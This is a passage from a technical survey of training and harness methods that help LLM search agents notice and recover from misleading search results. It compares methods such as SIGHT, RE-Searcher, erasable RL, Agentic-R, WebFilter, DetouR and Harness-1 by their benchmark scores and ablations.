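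The most informative runs covered 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, with and without the wrong guess, under four conditions:

- ordinary search;
- ordinary search, but with a gold page at the top of the first list of results;
- ordinary search, with a passage in the agent's instructions that does not settle the question;
- the same, but with a passage that does settle it (the decisive passage).

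| Comparison | Accuracy gain, Qwen3.5 | Accuracy gain, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page listed first, against ordinary search | 22.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Decisive passage, against ordinary search | 57.1 points | 26.0 points |
| Decisive passage, against gold page listed first | 34.7 points | 18.0 points |
| Decisive passage, against neutral passage | 51.0 points | 22.4 points |

Listing the gold page first helped much less than supplying its contents, because the agents often left the page unopened. They opened a decisive source in 36–46% of these runs, compared with 8–32% in ordinary search. One likely reason is that a gold page contains the final answer, so its title and short preview may look irrelevant to an agent that is still working on an early clue in its first search. In a separate test on 100 questions, Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from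 five to 20. The searches then returned 8.6 points more of the gold documents, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nemotron also often failed to stop searching. In 19 of its 51 runs with the decisive passage, it searched until the 20-round limit and then returned an empty answer, even when the program removed the search tool and asked for a final answer. When it did give a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. With the same passages and questions but no search tool, it was right 89% of the time, so it could use the passage. Pagadala and colleagues had switched off both models' reasoning mode and limited their output length in these runs, which may have made stopping harder. A strict scorer also rejected a few right answers because the model had put them in bold.

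In another experiment, without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the answer, with or without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. When the model's own earlier turn stated the wrong answer flatly ("The answer is ..."), Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. Of 523 questions, 102 went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The other three models lost two points or less. Nemotron repeated a flatly stated wrong answer 27.5% of the time, but one marked as a guess only 7.5% of the time. If search agents behave the same way, an extract that reads "Orson Welles wrote *The Trial*" would be harder to correct than one that reads "possibly Orson Welles".

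When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6. When they failed, Nemotron mostly agreed with the user, while gpt-oss-120b more often declined to answer.

The wrong answers in this study came from the models' memory, so the study does not test how an agent recovers from misreading a search result. The wrong guess also did less harm during ordinary searching than one might expect from the experiment without tools. On the 100 questions, it raised the share of runs that ended in the guessed answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. But Qwen3.5's accuracy fell only from 29% to 26%, and Nemotron's rose from 13% to 19%. Repeating an identical Qwen3.5 run moved its accuracy by four points, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect. Most of the runs that ended in the guess would probably have failed anyway.

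Telling the model to check was not enough to fix the problem. Pagadala and colleagues told Nemotron to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and test it against the evidence. With this instruction, it gave 29 correct answers out of 72 and declined to answer 13 times. Without it, Nemotron gave 31 correct answers and declined twice. The methods below therefore train the agent to check its searches.

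### SIGHT

*SIGHT*, from February 2026, uses the correct answer during training to work out which searches helped, and inserts hints into the rollout accordingly. After each search, the agent writes an extract of the useful evidence, much as AutoRefine's agent does. The program also scores each search result by comparing the model's probability of producing the correct answer before it reads the result, $p_{\text{before}}$, with the probability afterwards, $p_{\text{after}}$:

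$$\text{gain} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

If this value, called the information gain, is below 0, the result has made the correct answer less likely, and the program adds a hint to identify what is missing and write a new query for it. If the value is above 0.5, the program copies the rollout up to that point and starts a new branch from the copy, with a hint that the agent has found key information and should either answer or turn to the rest of the question. Between the two thresholds, the agent continues without a hint. The program also compares each query with earlier ones, and if they share most of their words (an F1 score of 0.8), it tells the agent to write a different query.

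Suppose the model starts with a 10% chance of answering "Vltava" to the Kafka question.

| Search result | Probability before | Probability after | Gain | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page on Kafka's life | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | Starts a new branch |
| A page on the Welles film | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 | Asks what is missing |
| A slightly useful page on a very hard question | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Starts a new branch |
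| A page that confirms a likely answer | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.31 | Nothing |

The last two rows show a weakness of the score. Because it measures the ratio between the two probabilities, doubling a tiny probability counts as a breakthrough, but raising an already high one to near certainty does not. The score is also calculated before the agent interprets the page. If the film page mentions Kafka's novel, it could raise the probability of "Vltava" and trigger the hint that the agent has found key information, but the agent could still mistake Welles for the author.

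One of the printed examples shows the score going wrong in another way. The question asks for the birth date of the director of the film *Insidious*. The agent identified James Wan and searched for his birth date, and the result gave it as 26 February 1977, but the program still inserted the hint for an unhelpful search. The agent wrote an extract that left out the date, then searched again with the same words and got nothing. It wrote down the date from the earlier result only after the program warned it about the repeated query. The hints are meant to show three corrections working together, but the one after the second search was mistaken and led to a wasted search.

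The program can compute the score only in training because the score depends on the correct answer. The loss excludes the hints, as it does retrieved text, so the agent learns from what it writes after a hint but does not learn to write hints. After training, the agent gets no hint when a search fails. It needs to have learned when to reconsider from rollouts in which the program always flagged failed searches.

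SIGHT's designers compared it with Search-R1 and with ARPO, which also branches its rollouts but does so where the model is most uncertain about what to write next. The tests used 512 questions from each of the six larger datasets and all 125 from Bamboogle.

| Method | 3B, average EM | 3B, searches per question | 7B, average EM | 7B, searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 32.37% | 2.18 | 38.10% | 2.11 |
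| ARPO | 36.00% | 3.10 | 39.75% | 2.15 |
| SIGHT | 37.30% | 1.71 | 40.66% | 1.59 |

At 3B, SIGHT has a clear lead over Search-R1, but its lead over ARPO is unclear. Of the 1.3 points between SIGHT and ARPO, 0.8 come from Bamboogle, where SIGHT answered seven more questions correctly. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, ARPO scored 17.4% and SIGHT 15.8% at 3B, and they tied at 7B.

The designers also removed parts of the method from the 3B agent.

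| Version | Average EM | Multi-hop EM | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37.30% | 33.44% | 1.71 |
| No reward for the extract | 36.45% | 33.23% | 1.50 |
| No extract | 36.89% | 32.82% | 1.66 |
| No hints | 35.66% | 31.75% | 2.03 |
| No branching and no hints | 36.42% | 32.59% | 2.07 |
| No extract and no hints | 35.85% | 32.75% | 1.65 |

The agent without branching or hints, which only writes extracts, scored 36.42%, four points above Search-R1. Recognising good and bad searches therefore accounts for less than a fifth of SIGHT's lead over Search-R1. Branching without hints did slightly worse than no branching, which suggests that the extra branches help only with hints. But all the versions scored within two points of each other, and differences that small could easily be chance. On MuSiQue, the version without branching or hints scored 17.0%, against 15.8% for the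 full method.

The SIGHT paper treats its agent's low number of searches as a sign that the agent avoids getting trapped by noise. On 809 test questions that GPT-5.2 judged to need at least three hops, SIGHT answered 32.0% correctly with an average of 2.21 searches, compared with 30.5% and 2.71 for ARPO and 25.4% and 3.42 for Search-R1. Searching for each fact separately would take at least three searches, so on many of these questions SIGHT must have found two facts on one page, skipped a hop by using its memory, or stopped early. An agent that notices its failed searches would be expected to search more when results are bad, and these figures show no sign that SIGHT does.

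### RE-Searcher

Fu and colleagues trained RE-Searcher in response to the instability they had measured. With each query, the agent writes a goal describing the information it is looking for. After reading the results, it writes "True" if they meet the goal. Otherwise, it writes "False", rewrites the query and searches again with the same goal. It may make up to five searches.

On the Kafka question, the agent might write the goal "find who wrote the novel *The Trial*". A page that credits Welles with writing the film doesn't meet this goal, so the agent should mark it "False" and search again. In a similar run that Fu and colleagues describe, the third search returned a page about a novel with the same title as the work the agent was looking for. The agent recognised the mismatch, changed one keyword and found the right page.

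The wording of the goal is critical, though. If the goal is only "find who wrote *The Trial*", the page for Welles's film seems to meet it. The agent then looks for Welles's birthplace and finds a page that meets that goal too. Its later judgements are all correct for the goals it has set, so they don't reveal the original mistake.

Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 example runs that GPT-4o had produced in this format. They then trained it with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. The reward combines exact match with a small format reward, and adds 0.1 for each search on which GPT-4o-mini agrees with the agent's "True" or "False". The judge sees only the goal, the results and the agent's judgement, so it cannot penalize a goal that no longer fits the question. (As printed, the formula gives a correct answer less reward if the rollout follows the format than if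 it breaks it. That is the opposite of the stated aim and probably a misprint.)

The extra reward also affects how much the agent searches. A rollout with a wrong answer gets 0.3 after one correctly judged search, including 0.2 for the format, and 0.7 after five. In a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO therefore favours the rollout that searched most, even if all its searches failed, as long as the agent marked them "False". This should counter the tendency of outcome training to reduce searching, but it also rewards useless searches.

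RE-Searcher's 7B model averaged 44.9% EM on the seven datasets, compared with 43.1% for the best 7B Search-R1 model. On the four multi-hop datasets, the averages were 40.0% and 36.1%, but on MuSiQue the two models scored about the same, at 19.4% and 19.6%. At 3B, RE-Searcher's lead was larger, 40.5% to 32.5%. Some of the lead may come from the GPT-4o examples, which Search-R1 did not have and which matter more for a small model that struggles with the format.

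Without the reward for correct judgements, the agent's "True" and "False" judgements agreed with GPT-4o-mini only about half the time, close to guessing. With the reward, agreement rose and stayed higher. Yet removing the reward lowered the average EM only from 39.7% to 38.9% in an ablation that apparently used the 3B model. In another, apparently with the 7B model, the reward added 6.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 6.9 on Bamboogle, but only 1.1 on HotpotQA and 1.4 on MuSiQue. Since an agent whose judgements were almost random did nearly as well on some of these tests, writing a goal and being allowed to try again may help even when the agent is poor at recognising a failed search.

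The best evidence for RE-Searcher's robustness is a test in which Fu and colleagues changed one word of the agent's first query. RE-Searcher lost far fewer correct answers than Search-R1, and even its 3B version lost fewer than the 7B Search-R1 model. Part of the advantage may come from a larger search budget, since RE-Searcher can make five searches and Search-R1 normally only three. If Search-R1 kept its usual limit in this test, it had two searches left to recover from the altered query, while RE-Searcher had four. Fu and colleagues did not report a comparison with equal budgets. They also found that RE-Searcher was steadier over two undisturbed runs. The 7B version was right in only one of the two runs on 8.7% of questions, about three points less than Search-R1 and close to GPT-4o's 8.3%.

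### Erasable Reinforcement Learning

SIGHT and RE-Searcher leave a failed search in the transcript and train the agent to respond to it. *Erase to Improve* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes the failed step and has the agent write it again. In each round, its agent writes an observation about the latest documents, an answer to the current sub-question (the sub-answer), and a new query.

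The program decides what to delete by scoring each step against labels in the training data, which come from MuSiQue and include the gold documents and the correct answer to each hop. The score for a search is StepSearch's reward, which is the new evidence found minus a penalty for repeated pages. The score for a sub-answer is its improvement in F1 over earlier attempts at the same hop, divided by the number of hops $m$:

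$$R_t^{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_i\; \max\big(\text{F1}(r_t, a_i) - u_i,\; 0\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the sub-answer, $a_i$ is the correct answer to hop $i$, and $u_i$ is the best F1 so far for that hop. The program then applies three rules:

- If the sub-answer's score is at or below a threshold, it deletes the observation, the sub-answer and the query that follows.
- If a later query's score is at or below a threshold, it deletes the query and keeps the observation and sub-answer.
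- If the very first query's score is at or below a separate threshold, it deletes everything and the agent starts again with a new plan.

In the Kafka example, suppose the agent reads the film page and gives "Orson Welles" as its sub-answer. None of the correct sub-answers contains those words, so the score is 0 and the program deletes the sub-answer. The agent then rereads the same page and may get the author right this time if the page mentions Kafka's novel.

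The rules can also delete good steps. Under StepSearch's reward, the search in rollout B that finally found Kafka's page scored about zero, so the program would delete it at any threshold. The film search scored about 0.13 and would survive a threshold of 0.1. Correct sub-answers can also score low on long questions. With four hops, a perfect sub-answer scores at most 0.25, so at a threshold of 0.3 the program would delete every correct one until the agent ran out of retries. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised the sub-answer threshold from 0.1 to 0.3. For searches after the first, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 worked best, and accuracy fell sharply at 0.20. Changing the threshold for the first search made almost no difference.

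In one published example of a useful correction, the question asks who wrote *The Road to* City A, where City A is the city that the radio station KFAB broadcasts from. The agent found Omaha, then searched for "The Road to Omaha actor" and got a page about Paul Newman. The program deleted the query, and the agent searched for the author instead and found Robert Ludlum. In another example, the agent was looking for the city where Chopin grew up and settled on his birthplace, Żelazowa Wola. After the program deleted that answer, the agent noticed that the documents gave Warsaw as his hometown. The printed version has the two sub-answers in the wrong order, so the program appears to reject Warsaw and accept the birthplace.

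The trained agent scored far better on average across the four multi-hop sets than agents that Wang and colleagues trained with an outcome reward. All the agents used the same PPO method and the 2018 version of Wikipedia.

| Training, base models | 3B, average EM | 7B, average EM |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 21.0% | 31.9% |
| StepSearch | 29.4% | 36.2% |
| Erasable reinforcement learning | 37.3% | 41.2% |

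The 7B agent also beat Search-R1 on MuSiQue, by 24.4% to 20.6%, although it had the advantage of being trained on MuSiQue questions. When it searched Google instead of the fixed Wikipedia corpus, it still beat the other methods on most datasets.

Deleting faulty steps accounts for only part of this gain. Without deletion, the 3B model still scored 30.6%, which is 9.6 points higher than with the outcome reward, presumably because that version kept the step rewards. Wang and colleagues report that the method corrected only 2.0% of errors in breaking down the question, 6.5% of failed searches and 9.6% of reasoning errors, so corrections alone could hardly produce large gains.

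In the ablations for the 7B model, removing the rule for the first query lowered EM by 3.2–3.4% of its value on all four test sets. Removing the rule for later queries lowered it by 5.3–5.5% on every set, and removing the rule for sub-answers by 9.7–9.9%. Separately trained models do not usually lose almost exactly the same fraction on four different datasets, particularly when one has only 125 questions. The order of importance is plausible, with correcting sub-answers mattering most, but the figures deserve less trust than their precision suggests.

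A more basic limitation is that deletion requires the correct answer to every hop, so it can't be used on a new question. During training, the program deletes "Orson Welles" before the agent continues, but in use the mistake stays in the transcript and the agent has to recognise it without help. Deletion therefore probably teaches an agent to avoid errors more than to recover from them.

The published failures fit this. In one, the agent had to find when the country containing Banir achieved unification. No result mentioned Banir, so the agent settled on Banagher, an Irish town with a similar name, searched for Irish unification, and answered 1922. The correct answer was 1963, for Malaysia. The trained agent had made the same kind of error as following Welles to Kenosha, and nothing in its later searches led it to question the first step.

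### WebSeer

*WebSeer* (He, Yang et al., 2026) lets the agent submit several answers to the same question during training. After each submission, the program reports whether the answer was right and, if not, its F1 score. The agent can then search more and submit again, up to 20 times. Each submission multiplies the final reward by a factor below 1, so the agent gets a higher reward for finding the right answer in fewer submissions. In testing, it gets one submission and no feedback.

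Suppose the agent submits "Pike River" and gets an F1 score of 0. It now knows that something went wrong but not at which hop, so it has to check its own steps to find the mistake about Welles. This is closer to real use than SIGHT's hints, which identify the failed search, but the agent still relies on the program's score to know that it should look for a mistake.

Before this stage, He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on runs in which it had proposed an answer, checked it with further searches, and revised it if the check failed. They kept only the runs in which the checks were accurate and the final answer was correct.

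With a 14B model and live web search, WebSeer answered 72.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly, as judged by another language model. The same base model with the same tools scored 67.9% without WebSeer's training. On MuSiQue, using a fixed copy of Wikipedia, WebSeer scored 35.0%, compared with 36.9% for a 14B Search-R1 model.

The ablation gives some evidence that repeated submissions help. After fine-tuning, the model scored 68.8% on HotpotQA. Reinforcement learning with a single submission lowered this to 67.3%, while training with repeated submissions raised it to 70.9%. The gap between the two is about 19 questions out of 512, and there was a similar gap on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Both kinds of training cut the number of tool calls roughly in half, from 13.4 to between seven and eight.

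The method did not work for small models. Fine-tuning a 7B model on these runs tripled its tool calls and lowered its accuracy on both tests. Reinforcement learning then helped little, and the small models produced repetitive text and malformed tool calls. He and colleagues conclude that checking and revising an answer over a long search requires a model above a certain size. This may also explain why the 3B and 7B agents above gained so little on MuSiQue.

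### Searching on, or starting again

An agent that notices a problem can continue its search or start over. Ordinary training may make both less likely. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AutoRefine and ReSeek agents wrote fewer distinct queries as training went on. An agent trained to judge whether it had enough evidence wrote more distinct queries and found more of the relevant documents.

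Searching further after an agent tries to stop helps in a minority of cases. *Harness-Search* (2026) describes a system with an auditor that can send the agent back to work. In 1,667 cases where the agent was about to stop without all the gold documents, further searching found at least one new gold document 347 times, or about one time in five. The other attempts may have failed because the agent was still following the same mistaken idea. Without the auditor, the system found 5.7 points less of the evidence.

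*SearchAuditor* (2026) took two agents' failed runs on 335 questions about recent facts and used GPT-5.5 to identify the step where each went wrong. It then kept each run up to that step, added advice on how to fix the error, and let the agent continue. Most forms of advice did no better than rerunning the agent from the original question without advice. The paper's explanation is that a resumed run keeps the text that led to the failure, and inaccurate advice then makes the agent more likely to stick to its faulty reasoning, while a fresh run starts without that text. A fresh run also gives the agent an ordinary second chance at the question.

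An agent can also discard most of its transcript but keep a note of what failed. In *Traverse* (2026), the agent decides when to do this. In one run, it searched for a baseball player on the assumption that he was on the current roster of the Japanese team Rakuten. When it couldn't find him, it noted that the assumption had failed, cleared its context, searched among former players and found the right one, Hiroaki Yamamoto. This example was chosen from successful runs, so it does not show how often the agent abandons a wrong assumption in time.

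## Improving the search tool and the agent's record of its findings

The *Traverse* agent recovered from its wrong assumption by writing a note about it and clearing its context. Some of this work can be done outside the agent's model. A better search engine can return fewer misleading pages, and the program that runs the agent can replace a wasted query, store what the agent has found, or stop it from answering too early. D2Plan did this in part by having a separate model filter passages.

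### Training the retriever along with the agent

Most search agents use an existing dense retriever such as E5. For the query "who wrote *The Trial*", such a retriever could rank the page on the film above the page on the novel. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains the retriever to rank passages higher when they lead the agent to the right final answer.

They collect rollouts from a search agent and retrieve 20 candidate passages for each query in them. Each passage gets two scores:

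- **Relevance.** Qwen2.5-72B compares the 20 passages and rates each from 0 to 100 on how well it answers the query. The datasets contain no answers to the agent's intermediate queries, so the same model first infers a likely one from the whole rollout and the correct final answer.
- **Correctness.** The agent continues the rollout from that query with only this passage as the result. The passage scores 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 if not.

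Passages rank by correctness first and by relevance within each group. The top passage becomes the positive example, provided that its final answer was right and its relevance is at least 60, and 15 lower-ranked passages become negative examples. If the top passage fails either condition, the query drops out of the training data. The retriever then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,z^+)}}{\sum_{z} e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,z)}}$$

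where $x$ is the vector for the original question and the current query together, $z^+$ is the vector for the positive passage, and the sum also covers the negatives.

In the Kafka example, the film page may look relevant, but a run that continues from it ends at the wrong answer, the Pike River, so the page ranks below one that names Kafka. The method helps less once the agent is on the wrong track. If the agent asks for Welles's birthplace, a passage about Kafka might still rescue the run, but the rule would discard the query because the passage has little relevance to it. The retriever therefore learns mostly to prevent wrong turns and learns less about correcting them.

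A printed example shows this kind of prevention. The question asks who founded the honky tonk (a country music bar) at the centre of John Travolta's third major acting role. With both retrievers, the agent first searched for "John Travolta third major acting role". E5 returned his biography, and the agent assumed the film was *Get Shorty*, searched for a bar that appears in none of the printed passages, and answered "Eddie Wilson". The trained retriever returned the page on *Urban Cowboy*, which names Gilley's Club, and one more search gave the founder, Mickey Gilley. The trained retriever may have preferred that page because the original question mentions a honky tonk, although the query doesn't.

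Training alternates between the agent and the retriever. The first agent trains with E5 as its retriever, using the same method as Search-R1, and its queries are then used to train a new retriever. A second agent trains with that retriever, and its queries are used to train the next retriever. A third round brought no improvement. The table gives exact match (EM) scores for a 7B agent.

| Agent | Retriever | Average, seven sets | MuSiQue |
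|---|---|---|---|
| First | E5 | 39.64% | 16.13% |
| First | First trained retriever | 42.26% | 16.63% |
| Second | First trained retriever | 44.14% | 19.23% |
| Second | Second trained retriever | 45.00% | 20.27% |
| Second | E5 | 41.74% | 17.74% |
| Second | REPLUG | 41.78% | 18.90% |

REPLUG trains a retriever to return passages that help a model answer after a single search. Agentic-R beat REPLUG by 4.0 points on the multi-hop sets and 2.2 on the single-hop ones, and reduced the number of searches by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA. This comparison favours Agentic-R because the second agent had trained with an earlier version of the same retriever. With R1-Searcher and SimpleDeepSearcher, two agents trained by other groups, Agentic-R led the next best retriever by about two points, which is a fairer estimate of its advantage.

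On MuSiQue, giving the first agent the first trained retriever raised its score by only half a point. Training a new agent with that retriever produced a larger gain of 2.6 points. Better search results seem to help on long chains mainly once the agent has learned to use them.

Liu and colleagues also removed each score in turn from the first round of retriever training. Removing relevance lowered the average by 1.7 points, and removing correctness lowered it by 1.1. On MuSiQue, removing correctness made almost no difference (16.71% without it, 16.63% with it), although that score is meant to catch relevant-looking passages that mislead the agent. The score may be too noisy, since it depends on how one continuation of the rollout ends.

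*CoSearch* (2026) trains the agent together with a model that ranks the documents, using GRPO for both. The relative improvement in F1 over Search-R1 was 6.6% for its 7B agent and 10.8% for its 3B agent.

### Source and date operators

On the live web, an agent can also restrict what the search engine returns. Google accepts operators such as "site:" for a single website, "after:" for recent pages, and quotation marks for an exact phrase. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use these operators in a system called WebFilter, described in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*.

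The prompt explains the operators and tells the model to use them, but without a specific reward for doing so, fewer than 10% of queries contained an operator. Dai and colleagues say this is because many search agents train on a fixed local collection, where operators don't exist, and because an outcome reward gives agents no incentive to use operators when plain queries work well enough.

WebFilter's reward is −1 for a badly formatted rollout. For the others it is

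$$R = 0.4\,z + 0.2\,c + 0.4\,\mathrm{F1}$$

where $z$ is 1 if a judge model accepts the answer and $c$ is 1 if the judge decides that the operators improved the search. If this sum is zero, the rollout still earns 0.1 for using any operator at all. A right answer is therefore worth 1 with a helpful operator and 0.8 without one. When a question defeats every attempt, GRPO magnifies this consolation reward as it does AutoRefine's small extract reward. If only one of the 16 rollouts in a group used an operator, it gets an advantage of +3.87, even if the operator was a pointless "AND".

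The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct as Dai and colleagues added each reward.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without either reward | 59.9% | 58.2% | 26.2% | 65.8% |
| With the operator reward | 60.1% | 65.3% | 27.6% | 65.2% |
| With the judge's scores as well | 65.2% | 67.5% | 29.0% | 74.3% |

The operator reward raised the share of queries with an operator to over 75%, but accuracy rose clearly only on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the gain on HotpotQA and Bamboogle came with the judge's scores. Those scores also reward correct answers in unexpected wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain comes from better searches.

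In one printed run, the agent needed film release dates and added "site:imdb.com" to its queries. In another, the results mixed up an astronomer and a psychologist with similar names, and the agent told them apart by limiting a search to Wikipedia. In a third, a Wikipedia-only search found nothing and the agent dropped the restriction.

Operators select pages by source, date or wording, so the agent still has to judge which page answers the question. A search limited to Wikipedia could still return the page on Welles's film. Operators should help more with outdated or false pages, like those that Hu and colleagues added to their prompts, but few questions in these test sets involve such pages. The prompt also recommends Wikipedia as a trusted site, which probably helps more on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA than it would elsewhere, because both draw their questions from Wikipedia. Dai and colleagues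 acknowledge that many remaining errors come from misreading pages that the search found.

### Following links from retrieved pages

A Wikipedia page on the film of *The Trial* is likely to link to the page on the novel. Search agents mostly ignore such links and write each query from what they have inferred. In *DetouR*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects four agents, including Search-R1, on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Of the HotpotQA gold pages that an agent never retrieved, 53–73% were linked from a page in the agent's top three results. About a quarter of the agents' follow-up queries nearly repeated an earlier one, and these near-repeats found one new gold page per hundred searches.

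DetouR is a program that sits between an existing agent and its search engine. It doesn't require retraining the language model or making extra searches, and it intervenes at two points.

DetouR replaces a search query that shares at least 80% of its distinct content words with an earlier one. The replacement combines the title of a linked page with the first six content words of the question. A small ranking model, trained on which links led to new gold pages, chooses the link. For example, one question asks where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. The first search returned her page, which links to her husband, Thomas Lincoln, but the agent searched for a man called Joseph Hanks. When its sixth query nearly repeated its fifth, DetouR searched for Thomas Lincoln instead.

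DetouR also chooses which ten passages a separate model reads to write the answer. A common way to merge several lists of results favours passages that appear in more than one, so when an agent repeats itself, the repeated passages push out a gold passage that only one search found. With that method, one agent's share of contexts that held all the gold passages peaked after a few searches and then fell by 10.9 points. DetouR instead scores each passage $d$ as

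$$s(d) = p(d) + \frac{0.2}{\pi(d)+1}$$

where $\pi(d)$ is its position, counting from zero, when the lists are simply interleaved. The term $p(d)$ comes from personalized PageRank, which starts at the pages that the question names and follows links at random, returning regularly to the start. Passages that it visits often score high, so Thomas Lincoln's page stays in because Nancy Lincoln's page links to it.

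Chen and colleagues enabled each part separately. The table shows averages across the four agents, with 1,500 questions per dataset and BM25 as the retriever. "Complete" is the share of questions for which the answering model received every gold passage.

| Version | 2Wiki, EM | 2Wiki, complete | HotpotQA, EM | HotpotQA, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 31.6% | 59.3% | 40.6% | 60.2% |
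| New queries only | 32.4% | 63.0% | 40.9% | 61.1% |
| New passage selection only | 34.1% | 64.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |
| Both | 35.6% | 70.4% | 42.0% | 70.4% |

Passage selection accounts for more of the gain. It also makes the rerouted queries more useful, because the ordinary merge often drops the pages they find. Following a random link lowered scores by only one point on 2WikiMultihopQA and less than half a point on HotpotQA, partly because no available link led to a new gold page for about 80% of the flagged queries.

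Links help an agent that is stuck more than one that is misled. If an agent has wrongly identified Welles as the author of *The Trial*, it will search for his birthplace, and DetouR lets this query through because it repeats nothing. The passage selection can make matters worse because it ignores the bracketed part of a title, so it treats "The Trial (1962 film)" as a page named in the question. Chen and colleagues saw errors of this kind when they gave Search-R1 its usual retriever, E5. PageRank started from pages about the wrong entity and moved related pages to the front, where they misled the answering model. After looking at the test questions, Chen and colleagues changed the rule for choosing starting pages. With the new rule, DetouR raised EM on HotpotQA from 42.9% to 44.5% but left it almost unchanged on 2WikiMultihopQA (36.9% and 36.8%).

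Even with BM25, Search-R1 gained only 2.3 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.6 on HotpotQA. It already finds many of the linked pages itself. On the live web, where search results rarely keep their links, three other agents gained an average of 1.3 and 0.2 points on 200 questions per dataset, which could be due to chance.

The model can still answer incorrectly when it has the right passages. For more than half of the wrong answers that remained with the new passage selection, it had received every gold passage. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the gold passages, it scored just 48.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3% on HotpotQA.

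### Storing evidence outside the context

DetouR doesn't change the agent's own transcript until the final answer. In a long search, the agent has to rely on that transcript to keep track of which pages were useful and what it has already checked. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moves this bookkeeping into the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools. Its agent, built on the open model gpt-oss-20b, returns up to 30 documents for another model to answer from.

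The harness stores the full text of every document found. At each turn it shows the agent a short summary with five main parts:

- the documents chosen so far (the curated set), each tagged with one of four levels of importance;
- other documents seen;
- past searches;
- names and dates that occur in several documents;
- the results of earlier checks.

The agent decides what to search for, which documents to keep or drop, and when to stop. To check a claim, it writes the claim and picks documents, and another model records whether each document supports it.

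These records help only if the agent uses them well. After the first successful search, the harness puts the top eight results into the curated set so that early training attempts do not all end with an empty set and the same reward. In the Kafka example, these results could include the film page, which the agent would have to remove. The check has the same weakness as RE-Searcher's goals, because a judge might accept a loosely worded claim such as "Orson Welles wrote *The Trial*".

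Jiang and colleagues first trained the agent on 899 runs by GPT-5.4, then with reinforcement learning on questions about US company filings. Most of the reward depends on finding gold documents and keeping them, but rollouts that use several different tools also earn a bonus of up to 0.15. Without the bonus, the agent learned to send many searches at once and mostly stopped curating and checking. The share of gold documents in its curated set then levelled off at about 53%, compared with 60% with the bonus. Rewarding mainly outcomes therefore left the new tools largely unused, much as WebFilter's model did not use operators until it was rewarded for using them.

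The agent's final curated set contained an average of 73.0% of the gold documents across eight benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for Tongyi DeepResearch, the next best open agent, and 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jiang and colleagues argue that the agent's skills transfer, because its lead over Context-1, an earlier 20B search agent, averaged 17 points on the four benchmarks absent from training and about eight on the other four. However, its lead over Tongyi DeepResearch was smaller on the benchmarks absent from training, at six points compared with 17 on the others.

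Other tests try to isolate the effect of the harness. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 with no extra training kept 51.1% of the gold documents in a minimal harness, 80.7% in Context-1's harness and 84.9% in this one, so the earlier Context-1 design already provided most of the improvement over the minimal harness. Jiang and colleagues also tested the trained agent on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with parts of the harness switched off, and counted how many of the documents containing the answer it kept.

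| Version | Share of answer documents kept |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 66.7% |
| No importance tags | 61.4% |
| No checking of claims | 64.1% |
| None of the added mechanisms | 62.4% |

Removing the tags alone hurt performance more than removing everything, so the test is too small to rank the parts. The test also removes mechanisms the agent trained with, and any unfamiliar change may hurt performance. The printed example for the checking tool is odd too, because the successful run with the full harness never used the tool. Keeping more gold documents also doesn't guarantee better answers, as Pagadala and colleagues found when they increased the number of results per search. However, when Jiang and colleagues gave the curated sets to four other models, those models answered more accurately than they did with sets from the other open agents.

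### A separate check before stopping

In Harness-1, the same model searches, curates and decides when to stop. *Harness-Search*, the system with the auditor, splits these jobs into three roles, all filled by one model without extra training. A retrieval policy proposes each action, a memory operator updates the stored evidence, and the auditor decides whether the search may end. After five searches in a row, the policy must curate and then either change direction or ask to stop.

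The auditor first tries to write an answer from the curated documents alone. It then checks whether anything is missing, whether the documents support each claim, and whether the facts connect. If it finds a problem, it describes the gap, and the policy has to search in a new direction. For the Kafka question, an auditor that reads the film page carefully might notice that the page does not identify Welles as the novel's author.

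In 347 of the 1,667 rejections already described, the agent kept searching and found a new gold document. In another 1,277, it had already found every gold document. Some of these rejections may have been useful, if the agent had found the evidence but failed to curate it. Others probably led to wasted searches.

The ablations used gpt-oss-20b on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Version | Gold documents kept |
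|---|---|
| Full system | 57.8% |
| No memory operator | 44.7% |
| No auditor | 52.1% |
| No change-of-direction planner | 52.6% |
| No relevance judge | 53.0% |
| One agent with the same kinds of tools | 54.4% |
| One agent told to play all three roles | 55.4% |

Storing evidence properly contributed the most, more than twice as much as the auditor. Splitting the work among separate roles added only 2.4 points over a single agent that plays all three, less than the variation between random seeds (55.0% to 61.5%). The limit on consecutive searches, which forces the model to curate, seems to matter more than separate roles. Without it, the system kept only 35.4% of the gold documents because the model often failed to curate in time.

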